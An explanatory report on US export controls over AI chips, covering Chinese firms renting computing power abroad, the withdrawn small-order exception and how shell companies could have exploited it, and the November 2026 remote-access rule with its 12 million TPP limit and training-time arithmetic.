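Losing computing power abroad would be serious for some companies. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, who said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its computing power abroad. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is less exposed because it built up a stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans. Jacobs reports that it had enough to keep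 training inside China.

ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the November rule actually stops would delay China's computing power for frontier training by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The total delay therefore depends heavily on how much the rule stops, and a delay in computing power need not delay Chinese models equally. IFP estimates, according to ServerNews, that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, while the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP attributed part of this difference to distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

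Ending a rental also does not affect the models a customer has already trained. A finished model is a file of numbers, and one with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up about a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can transfer in less than a day. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies train models abroad and then deploy them in China. A director of GDS told the outlet that US controls restrict chip shipments but not the movement of data.

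During the rental, renting has few disadvantages, because the same chips train a model equally fast whoever owns them. A tenant avoids the cost of buying the hardware and can switch to newer chips when the lease ends, whereas the owner of an H200 still has the old chip. Cutting off access matters most for training runs that haven't started and for services that Chinese companies run for users from data centers abroad. How much the United States gains depends on how quickly models become outdated. Losing the next training run is a large setback if a model is obsolete within a year, but the cutoff may come too late if an older model is good enough for the purpose that worries Washington, such as designing weapons.

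### Visibility and revenue

Another argument for renting is that data center operators can monitor their tenants, which the US government cannot do with servers in China. So far, this advantage has been mostly theoretical. ChinaTalk argued in April that the government needed customer checks or something similar to find out how China was using rented chips, and outside estimates of the rented share of Chinese companies' computing power have ranged from a fifth to more than a third. Providers of bare servers also see little of what their tenants do.

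The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer renting in third countries to renting in the United States because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence within its own borders. The November rule might change that preference, since it doesn't cover data centers in the United States. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese developers will start renting in Virginia, although it expects BIS to clarify the rule. Renting there would let them keep their access to the chips but make it easier for US authorities to monitor them.

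Renting also earns money for US companies. Nvidia is paid for the chips whether Chinese companies buy or rent them, and an American cloud provider such as Oracle may earn the rent as well. Supporters of access argue that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and help it become a stronger competitor.

This argument is weaker in the short term, because Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace the rented ones. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of what Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews, and a shortage of advanced memory holds back production. Nvidia would also lose little if other customers bought the chips instead. H200 sales to China did not appear to be changing its push for domestic chips, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the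 Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

On balance, renting a given chip to a Chinese company gives the United States more control than selling it one. But until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent unlimited numbers of chips better than those they could buy, and the US government made little use of that control. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS had not historically used license conditions to restrict foreign data centers. Cutting off access may also make later threats to do so less effective, because it gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to stockpile chips, as DeepSeek did.

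## How did the exception for small chip orders work, and what could it let through?

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was meant for ordinary buyers. It would have let each recipient outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. An H100 cost very roughly $25,000 at the time, so a full year's allowance would have cost more than $40 million. Because BIS never enforced the rule, the exception can only be judged by its text, some arithmetic and the arguments people made about it.

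### Why exempt small orders?

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters needed a license to ship AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the rule would have extended that requirement to the whole world. Without exceptions, a Swiss hospital or a Chilean university would have had to apply for permission to buy a single server. BIS staff must check the buyer in each application, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review it too, so thousands of harmless applications would have left less time for the suspicious ones.

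The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the rule, said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below the limit. It listed universities, medical institutions and research organizations as typical buyers. The rule also capped most countries' imports of computing power at 790 million TPP each (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 through 2027. Small orders did not count toward these caps, so a university would not have had to compete with cloud companies for its country's quota. The exception mattered most in capped countries, since 18 close allies faced no restrictions on chip sales.

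The other reason was low risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the exception was meant to let other buyers acquire amounts of computing power too small to threaten national security. A cluster of 1,700 H100s is large for a university, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built one of about 100,000 in 2024. The reasoning works for a single buyer but fails if somebody can combine many buyers' chips.

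### The terms of the exception

The exception was section 740.29 of the EAR, *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. It allowed exports and reexports of up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year to a single "ultimate consignee". The EAR normally uses this term for the party abroad that finally receives the goods, but for this exception BIS defined it as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership over the items", so a company could not get a second allowance by ordering through a subsidiary.

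The exception covered chips in the top class, 3A090.a, and the servers that contain them. Sellers could not use it for buyers in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, restricted companies in other countries, anyone on the Entity List, or any other end use or end user that the EAR prohibit.

The exception also excluded in-country transfers, so a distributor in Brazil could not have imported 1,000 chips and then sold them to local customers from stock. Shipments could pass through intermediaries, but the seller had to know who would finally own the chips before sending them.

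The seller first had to get a signed certificate from the recipient, with the signer's name and title. In it, the recipient confirmed that it knew the chips were coming under this exception, agreed not to pass them to a prohibited user or use, and certified that it had not already received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception that year. The seller had to email BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before large shipments. The threshold was "an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000", presumably meaning that amount or more, which is 203 H100s. Twenty-five servers with eight H100s each come to 3,166,400 TPP, so a seller could have sent that many at a time without advance notice.

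The recipient was mainly responsible for tracking the running total. The limit applied to shipments from all sellers combined, but each seller knew only about its own. The recipient had to notify BIS once it had received the maximum, but nobody had to report its total before then. On the certificate, the recipient had to state only whether it had already reached the limit. A company with 1,600 H100s from one seller could therefore have truthfully signed a certificate for 1,600 more from another, even though the second shipment would have broken the limit. The second seller would have found out only by asking how many chips the company had already received.

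BIS might not have noticed either. The certificate needed only a general description of the goods, such as "Boards classified under ECCN 4A090.a", and had no space for a quantity. BIS could have checked export filings for shipments leaving the United States, because the government gave the exception its own filing code (*New BIS License Type C75*, 2025). But chips that go directly from a Taiwanese factory to a foreign buyer do not normally appear in US filings.

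One clause loosened the limit for companies headquartered in listed allied countries. They could count chips they owned against the allowance of a different company that would operate them. BIS was probably thinking of firms that own servers and have local partners run them. The text did not limit how many operators an owner could have, so a Dutch firm with partners in ten countries could have used ten allowances instead of one.

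### Adding up a year's orders

Suppose a Brazilian holding company owns a hospital chain and a bank. In February the hospital chain receives 50 servers with eight H100s each, which uses 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP. In May the bank receives 800 H200s, which have the same TPP per chip and use another 12,665,600. The parent company has now used 18,998,400 and has 7,901,600 left for the year, even though different subsidiaries placed the two orders, perhaps with different sellers.

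If the software firm wanted Nvidia's newer B200s in October, the rest of its allowance would have covered 219 of them, enough for 27 eight-chip servers, based on National Law Review's figure of about 36,000 TPP per chip. To buy a 28th server, the firm would have needed a license or had to wait until January 1, when the allowance reset.

State ownership would have been harder to handle, because section 740.29 does not address whether two public universities owned by the same state are each their own ultimate parent or share a single allowance. On a strict reading, all the public universities in a country could have had to share 1,699 H100s a year, which would have defeated much of the exception's purpose.

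### How many recipients would a large cluster take?

One allowance covered 1,699 H100s (26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 = 1,699.09). Gathering 10,000 H100s in one calendar year would have taken six recipients, and 100,000 would have taken 59.

A buyer who spread orders across two calendar years would have needed about half as many recipients. The limit applied to each calendar year, so a recipient could have taken 1,699 chips in December and another 1,699 in January. Three recipients could have gathered 10,000 H100s this way within a few weeks, and 30 could have gathered 100,000. Small orders also did not count toward the national caps, so 30 recipients in one country could have imported more chips in a single year than the country's three-year cap.

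This is legal if the recipients really are separate companies buying for themselves. The worry is that a single buyer is behind all of them, in which case how the exception would have applied depends on how that buyer arranged the purchases.

The simpler arrangement is a set of shell companies with one hidden owner. Because that owner is the ultimate parent of them all, they share one allowance. Every certificate signed after the first 1,699 chips would be false, and the shipments would violate the EAR.

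In the other arrangement, 59 companies with different owners each buy chips and rent them to the same customer. The definition of the recipient depended on who owned the chips, not on who used them, so each company would have had its own allowance. If the customer were Chinese and used most of the data center, BIS would now say that the chips needed a license under the headquarters test. In 2025, however, a seller could have shipped to all 59 companies in good faith.

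### Signs of common control

Shell companies often share a registered address, directors, phone number or lawyer, and tend to be only a few months old when they place their first order. They may have no employees, or no business that needs $40 million of chips. Their money may all come from one bank account or lender. Any one of these facts can be innocent, since thousands of real companies use the same few incorporation agents, but several together would be hard to explain.

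The physical evidence is probably better. Training one model on 100,000 H100s requires placing the chips close together and connecting them with very fast links. Fifty-nine supposedly unrelated companies would therefore have sent identical servers to the same site, along with much more networking equipment than 59 separate systems would need. The site would also draw around 140 megawatts. High-speed links between the companies' servers would be suspicious, though a shared building by itself would not be, because many companies rent space in the same data center.

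Nobody was in a position to see all of this. A seller might have dealt with only two or three of the companies. The data center's operator would have seen the servers arrive, but the exception gave it no duties. BIS would have received every certificate, but the certificates did not have to state the delivery address, so BIS would have had to find the connections itself.

### The argument in 2025

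Critics at the time mostly talked about smuggling. In April 2025, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, urged the government to reduce the number of H100s that buyers in the capped countries could order without review. The same month, Reuters reported that officials were considering a limit of 500. Under that limit, gathering 10,000 H100s in one calendar year would have taken 20 recipients, and gathering 100,000 would have taken 200. Running 200 convincing shell companies is much harder than running the 59 needed under the existing limit, but a lower limit would also have required more universities and hospitals to apply for licenses.

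The exception guarded against shell companies by combining all purchases under the ultimate parent, so a corporate group could not claim that its subsidiaries were separate recipients. It also required a named person to sign a statement for the purchases. These safeguards work well against a company that is careless or only stretching the rules, but much less well against deliberate fraud. BIS did not require recipients to submit ownership documents, so it would have depended on the word of the people with the most reason to lie.

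A stronger defense of the exception is that the rules actually in force in 2025 were looser for some countries. Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 40 or so countries on the license list. A company there could have bought 100,000 H100s without a license, a certificate or any notice to BIS, as long as it was not a restricted company and the seller had no knowledge of a prohibited buyer or use behind the purchase. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the same purchase through the exception would have required dozens of recipients and a signed certificate for each. The exception was a weak point in a strict rule, but the rule would still have made large-scale diversion through those countries harder than it was in 2025.

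### Withdrawal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15 (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026).

BIS removed the exception on November 19, 2026, as part of the remote-access rule. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), shipments already on their way could still use an exception they had qualified for if they were completed within 30 days.

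The exception never operated as BIS designed it, because the worldwide license requirement that would have made most buyers rely on it never applied. The exception was formally in effect by early 2025, so a seller may have claimed it then for a country where exports already required a license. Any such shipments would reveal little about how it would have worked under the worldwide requirement. It is unknown how many shell companies would have appeared or how many BIS would have caught.

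### Rules that people confuse with it

Two other exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), cover weaker chips in any quantity. As BIS set it up in 2023, NAC was for China and the other embargoed destinations and required sellers to notify the government before shipping. BIS added ACA in April 2024 "to pair with" NAC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). ACA was for the other listed countries and required no advance notice.

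Both exceptions depend on the type of chip. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* points out that BIS left unclear the phrase "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter", which helps decide whether a powerful chip qualifies. A seller could use these exceptions for 10,000 eligible gaming cards but not for one H100. The small-order exception would have covered the H100 but not the weaker data-center chips in class 3A090.b.

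License Exception LVS, the limited-value exception, lets sellers ship some controlled goods to many countries without a license if the order is below a dollar limit that BIS sets, often a few thousand dollars. Sellers may not split a large order to get under the limit, and a recipient's yearly total for one type of good may not exceed 12 times the limit. BIS has not made LVS available for the AI chip and server classes, so it does not cover even a single AI chip.

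The de minimis rule determines whether a foreign-made product that contains US parts is subject to the EAR, so it is not an exception to a license requirement. For most destinations, the product is outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, the limit is 10 percent. A $100,000 Japanese machine with $20,000 of controlled US parts could normally go to Vietnam without involving BIS, unless the foreign direct product rule covered it.

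The de minimis rule does little to exempt AI servers from export controls, because the chips make up most of a server's value and the foreign direct product rule has no minimum value. The November 2026 rule also limits the exemption. According to Holland & Knight, a company can't use the exemption if it has reason to know, at any point in the chain of development, production or use, that the product will be used in a way the new data center control restricts.

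### Where a small order needs a license now

Now that the small-order exception is gone, a single chip generally needs a license wherever a large order does. According to A&O Shearman, BIS still applies its 2023 presumptions of denial or approval to restricted companies and the countries on the older list, but it considers certain lower-performance chips for China case by case. The United Arab Emirates has a separate exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

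The biggest change for small buyers is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A Brazilian hospital now needs a license to buy a single H100. Before November 19, 2026, it could have bought any number without one, and under the AI Diffusion Rule it could have bought up to 1,699 a year. A hospital or laboratory whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States does not need a license, but its supplier must send BIS monthly reports.

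In most of Europe and in Japan, an ordinary buyer needs no license, whether for one chip or 10,000. The main risk for sellers is a data center that rents computing power to restricted companies. If a seller knows that the data center provides them with more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the seller needs a license to send it even one more server. That threshold is less than half the old yearly allowance.

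## When does renting out computing power abroad now need a US license?

A data center operator outside the United States now needs a BIS license before it gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP of covered chips. A seller also needs a license to supply a data center that it knows provides or will provide that much access. BIS added both requirements to the EAR, in section 744.24, through the remote-access rule. According to National Law Review, the rule also restricts two other ways a Chinese company could get computing power it may not buy. It requires licenses for five more countries, which is meant to stop smugglers from diverting chips through them, and its new limits on foreign chip factories make it harder to have a Chinese design manufactured abroad.

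### Covered chips and data centers

Section 744.24 covers the AI chips in ECCN 3A090 (including the weaker data-center chips in 3A090.b), the computers and servers in ECCN 4A090, and the associated software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it excludes 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip. It includes the related ".z" items, which have the computing power of a controlled chip or server but appear in the EAR under another heading, often encryption.

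The rule can apply to data centers in any country except the United States, whatever the operator's nationality. WilmerHale points out that it has no exception for data centers abroad run by US companies, so the limit applies to Oracle in Johor just as it would to a Malaysian operator.

### The limit in hardware

BIS did not convert 12 million aggregate TPP into numbers of chips. National Law Review did, using approximate figures for each product:

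| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The limit is on computing power, so it allows fewer chips of each new generation. Nvidia sells its newest chips mainly in racks, and an operator can rent out only three GB300 racks without a license.

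A cluster of 758 H100s is small for the industry, drawing roughly 1.1 megawatts including servers and cooling. In its May 2025 guidance on which data centers sellers should look at more closely, BIS used a figure of 10 megawatts for the whole site.

Aggregate TPP does not measure time, so a Chinese company exceeds the limit by renting 800 H100s for a weekend but not by renting 700 for five years. The measure is also hard to apply when many cloud customers share a pool of chips. Suppose a company's jobs can run on any of 5,000 H100s but never use more than 500 at once. Counting the most chips it uses at once gives 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, while counting all the chips it could use gives 79 million.

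### Linked data centers

An operator must add up the access it provides across "linked data centers". In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as sites whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Without this rule, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of five neighboring buildings and stay under the limit in every one.

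An internet connection alone can't be enough to link two sites, since almost every data center has one. BIS's wording, as WilmerHale quotes it, is that the sites work "as a unified whole". It is less clear whether two sites count as linked if they do only some of the listed things. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, joins the listed things with "or", while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster join them with "and". If "or" is right, two sites that only back up each other's data might count as linked.

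Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. An operator could do this for a good reason, such as keeping its records simple, or to rent more to the same customer.

### Access "to or for" a restricted company

The limit applies to access that a data center provides "to or for" restricted companies. It therefore covers ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore but apparently not a German carmaker's Shanghai office, even if the office's engineers log in from China. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong.

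The law firm Katten lists 24 countries in Country Group D:5, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives 22. The difference hardly matters for the largest data centers, whose known restricted customers are Chinese, but a provider with a customer from a smaller country should check the current list in the EAR.

The word "for" extends the rule to a customer's own customers. BIS says in the preamble that the control covers access for an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. (BIS writes "SI", for super intelligence, because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.) If a Singapore startup rents 2,000 H100s in Johor to build a model for a Beijing bank, the data center is providing access for the bank, even though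 the bank never logs in.

The part about "providing SI models" could apply to many companies. A French developer might train a model on 5,000 rented H100s for its own customers worldwide and later sell a copy to a Chinese retailer. On a literal reading, the developer now provides models to a restricted company, so its 5,000 chips could count toward the limit. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download also, in a sense, provides it to Chinese companies. BIS probably did not intend either result, but a cautious data center may still ask customers who they sell to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators will need to change their contracts to find out.

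### Sellers, operators and changes of use

A seller needs a license only if it has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that the chips are going to a data center that exceeds or will exceed the limit. BIS presumes this knowledge if the data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, unless the seller resolves the problem first. BIS can also notify a company that particular shipments need a license because the risk of a prohibited use is unacceptable. After such a notice, the company can no longer cite its lack of knowledge as a reason not to get a license.

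The license requirement continues after delivery. Suppose a seller ships 2,000 H100s to a data center in Osaka that has no restricted customers. The shipment needs no license. If the data center rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company two years later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a license. The seller has done nothing wrong if it did not know about the plan. The operator is responsible even if it bought the data center from someone else and played no part in importing the chips.

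According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who ships covered items without a license on or after the effective date must tell the foreign recipient that a later change to the restricted use needs BIS's authorization. The shipper must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. Katten says the notice must be in writing. A written notice would be useful evidence against a recipient who later claimed not to have known about the rule.

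### How BIS will treat applications

An operator above the limit has to apply for a license, because section 744.24 allows no license exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, whereas it presumes denial for most sales to restricted companies. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance, on paper, of getting approval to rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia than to buy them. That advantage may disappear if the company uses more than half of the data center, because BIS says the older headquarters test then applies as well.

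It is hard to predict how many licenses BIS will grant. BIS returned Alibaba's and ByteDance's applications for chips in their own Southeast Asian data centers without acting on them, which is a discouraging precedent for companies that rent computing power to the two firms.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system" does not need a license. Holland & Knight quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or recommending products, services or content. The rankings can draw on a user's behavior, transaction history or the features of the items. Online shops use such systems to suggest products, and social media companies use them to choose the next video. BIS excluded these systems because, in its view, their functions do not pose the same threat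 to national security.

For a company like ByteDance, which runs one of the best-known recommender systems, this could free a lot of rented capacity from the limit. But systems that generate text, images, audio, video, software or other new content do not qualify, and neither does a cluster that both ranks videos and trains a chatbot, because it is not exclusively a recommender.

The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS online. According to Katten, the report must identify the customer, state the aggregate TPP provided and describe the supplier's checks. BIS will therefore know which large clusters suppliers claim the exclusion for, even if it is hard to prove what runs on them.

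Katten also found a contradiction in the rule's preamble. BIS says in the summary that the license requirement will not apply to commercial recommender systems, but says elsewhere that operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. The regulation's text contains the exclusion and would normally prevail over the preamble. Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

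### The dates

BIS's press release on the rule is dated November 15, 2026, but most law firms give the release date as November 16, when BIS filed the rule for public inspection. The rule took effect on November 19, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way ran until December 19.

A data center that was already providing restricted companies with a "significant" amount of computing power before publication has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have the license by then, not just a pending application. The EAR allow the government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application, not counting time the applicant takes to answer questions, so an operator that applied on the effective date could still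 be waiting at the deadline.

The 90 days also appear to cover only the services an operator already provides. If a data center was above the limit on November 19 and ordered new servers in December, a supplier that knew about the data center's customers would have needed a license for the order.

The rule is already in force, but the public can send BIS comments on it until January 19, 2027. Some accounts, including Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), give the deadline as January 18, which is 60 days after publication. That day is a federal holiday, which probably explains why Morrison Foerster and others give the 19th.

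### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send covered chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This applies to orders of any size. BIS chose these five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

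BIS will also decide these applications case by case. It will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement, so a buyer's chances depend partly on its government. Most license exceptions do not apply, but a few remain available in some circumstances, including one for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment.

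No license is needed under this requirement if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. However, the supplier must send BIS a report by the first business day of the month after each transaction, so a shipment on Friday, January 29, 2027, must be reported by Monday, February 1. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other end users, the product with its ECCN and TPP, the quantity and the date.

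The exclusion does not affect the limit on remote access. A US cloud company can bring 10,000 H100s into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one under section 744.24 if it plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company.

Holland & Knight also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Exporters already needed a license there under the 2023 rule, so the exception for preapproved companies may matter more than the requirement.

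BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible responses it mentions are import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system, along with Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreigners involved. The threat of measures against a whole country could influence its government more than penalties against one operator would. Malaysia, for example, has a lot of other trade with the United States to protect.

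### Chips that foreign factories make to order

A company that designs its own AI chips could have them made abroad and install them in a data center there. Manufacturers of the most advanced chips already had to presume that such chips were in class 3A090.a and meant for data centers, unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the listed countries or the five new ones.

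Factories also need a license to ship 3A090.a chips to any destination if BIS has neither "approved" nor "authorized" the chips' designer. Holland & Knight notes that this could immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers. They cannot qualify as authorized, so they avoid the requirement only if BIS has already approved them individually.

### Three cases in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor with 5,000 H100s, all of which it imported in 2025, and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company that builds language models.

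The rental comes to 600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200 aggregate TPP, so the operator does not need a license under section 744.24. That leaves 2,500,800 TPP under the limit, enough for 157 more H100s or 69 B200s. Under the older control, however, BIS would say that the original shipment had needed a license if the site had fewer than 1,200 H100s, because the Chinese company would be using more than half of them.

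In January 2027 the customer asks for 200 more. The total would be 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600, which is above the limit, so the operator has to get a license before it provides them. The 90-day period does not help, because the operator was below the limit when BIS published the rule. Without a license, it can add at most 157. If it provides all 200 without one, any seller that knows about the rental needs a license under section 744.24 to send the data center more chips, even if a Malaysian bank is going to use them.

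The answer is less certain if the extra 200 chips are for a second, unrelated Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must count separate restricted customers together. BIS refers in the preamble to access for both "an entity" and "companies". WilmerHale's description suggests a single total for all restricted companies, whereas Katten advises operators to track each customer group. A single total fits the rule's purpose better, since two Chinese companies could otherwise rent separately and share the results, so an operator that counts them separately is taking a risk.

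Now suppose the operator has two sites, in Johor and Batam, and rents the Chinese company 400 H100s at each. Each rental comes to 6,332,800 TPP. If software runs the two sites as one system and moves jobs between them, they are linked data centers, so the total is again 12,665,600 TPP and the operator needs a license. If each site has its own systems and the customer logs in to them separately, the operator does not need one.

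The customer could link the two clusters itself by renting them as separate systems and installing its own software to divide a training run between them. The operator's network would then carry the traffic between the sites, perhaps without the operator knowing what it was for. BIS could argue that the sites are linked, because the definition refers to networks that enable sites to operate together, but it would have trouble showing that the operator knew.

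### What the rule leaves outside

National Law Review interprets the limit as not applying to data centers in the United States. If an operator links a site in Virginia with one in Johor, it is not obvious whether the chips in Virginia count toward the total for Johor.

The limit also does not apply to the total that one company rents from unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten operators, for a total of 7,570 chips, almost ten times the limit, without any operator needing a license under section 744.24. The rule's regular reports cover recommender systems and shipments to US-headquartered buyers, so nobody has to tell BIS about an ordinary rental below the limit. BIS could notify each operator that it needs a license, but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

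Under the 90-day provision, operators that already had restricted customers need a license if they provide a "significant volume of compute power", but BIS did not define the phrase there. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the threshold used in the rest of the section. On that reading, an operator that was renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company in November 2026 can continue without a license. If BIS meant a lower threshold, the operator could unknowingly miss the deadline.

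BIS did not define "remote access" either, so it is unclear whether the rule covers customers who use a model without renting chips. For example, a Chinese company may pay a Singapore firm for answers from a model running on chips in a Johor data center. BIS might say that the firm is providing a model to a restricted company. But several thousand customers may be using the same chips, and the rule includes no method for working out how much of the chips' TPP to count toward each customer.

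Finished models are easier to move than before because BIS has deleted ECCN 4E091, the classification that the AI Diffusion Rule created for the numerical weights of certain advanced AI models. If a Chinese company trains a model on 700 rented H100s in Johor, section 744.24 does not stop it from copying the model to Shanghai.

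## What could a restricted company train, fine-tune or run below the 12 million limit?

A restricted company can rent up to 757 H100s from one foreign operator without triggering the new limit, as long as it uses no more than half of the data center. With that many chips, it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. DeepSeek-V3's Chinese developer compared it to the leading American models of late 2024. The company could also fine-tune a model of that size in hours or days, and run one for millions of people. To train a model on the scale of the largest American ones in a useful time, it would have to combine chips from many data centers.

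### From chips to operations

The work that a cluster does is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For 757 H100s at 35 percent utilization over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the product is:

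757 × 989.5 trillion × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Two well-documented training runs support the 35 percent utilization figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used 2.664 million hours of chip time for this stage on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links, so its utilization was 35 percent. The same calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) also gives 35 percent.

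These figures use the H100's speed at 16 bits. Its 8-bit speed is twice as high, and many developers now do much of their training at 8 bits, so the answer for 90 days depends on precision as well as utilization:

| Utilization | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 35% | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

The higher figures in the 8-bit column are optimistic. DeepSeek trained V3 largely at 8 bits and achieved only about 17 percent of the chips' peak 8-bit performance.

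Chip generation has little effect on the peak speed available under the limit. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so the limit caps an operator at 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, whether it supplies 757 H100s or 333 of the newer B200s. The B300 is an exception, because Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed but not its 8-bit speed. An operator can rent out only 222 of them, which together are about a third slower at 8 bits than 333 B200s. Newer chips do have more memory and faster links, which can raise utilization.

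### Training a model from scratch

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for all of V3's training, which would take 757 chips 153 days. The figure is at least plausible, though some people have doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours from general formulas and the model's published size.

V3 is now two years old. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek's 2026 flagship. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or nearly 14 months at the limit. 8-bit training at the same utilization would take about 7 months.

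Larger models would take impractically long to train below the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

| Model | Computing power used in training | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million H800-hours | 5 months |
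| DeepSeek V4 Pro | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations | 14 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.5 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million H100-hours | 4.7 years |
| Grok 4 | 246 million H100-hours | 37 years |

An estimate based on the number of operations used to train Grok 4, rather than on chip-hours, gives 60 years at 35 percent utilization. The two estimates are consistent only if xAI trained largely at 8-bit precision. Epoch warns that both rest on vague public statements by xAI, but even if the true figure were a third as large, the run would take more than a decade.

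Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month. A tenant at the limit would take two and a half years to complete one.

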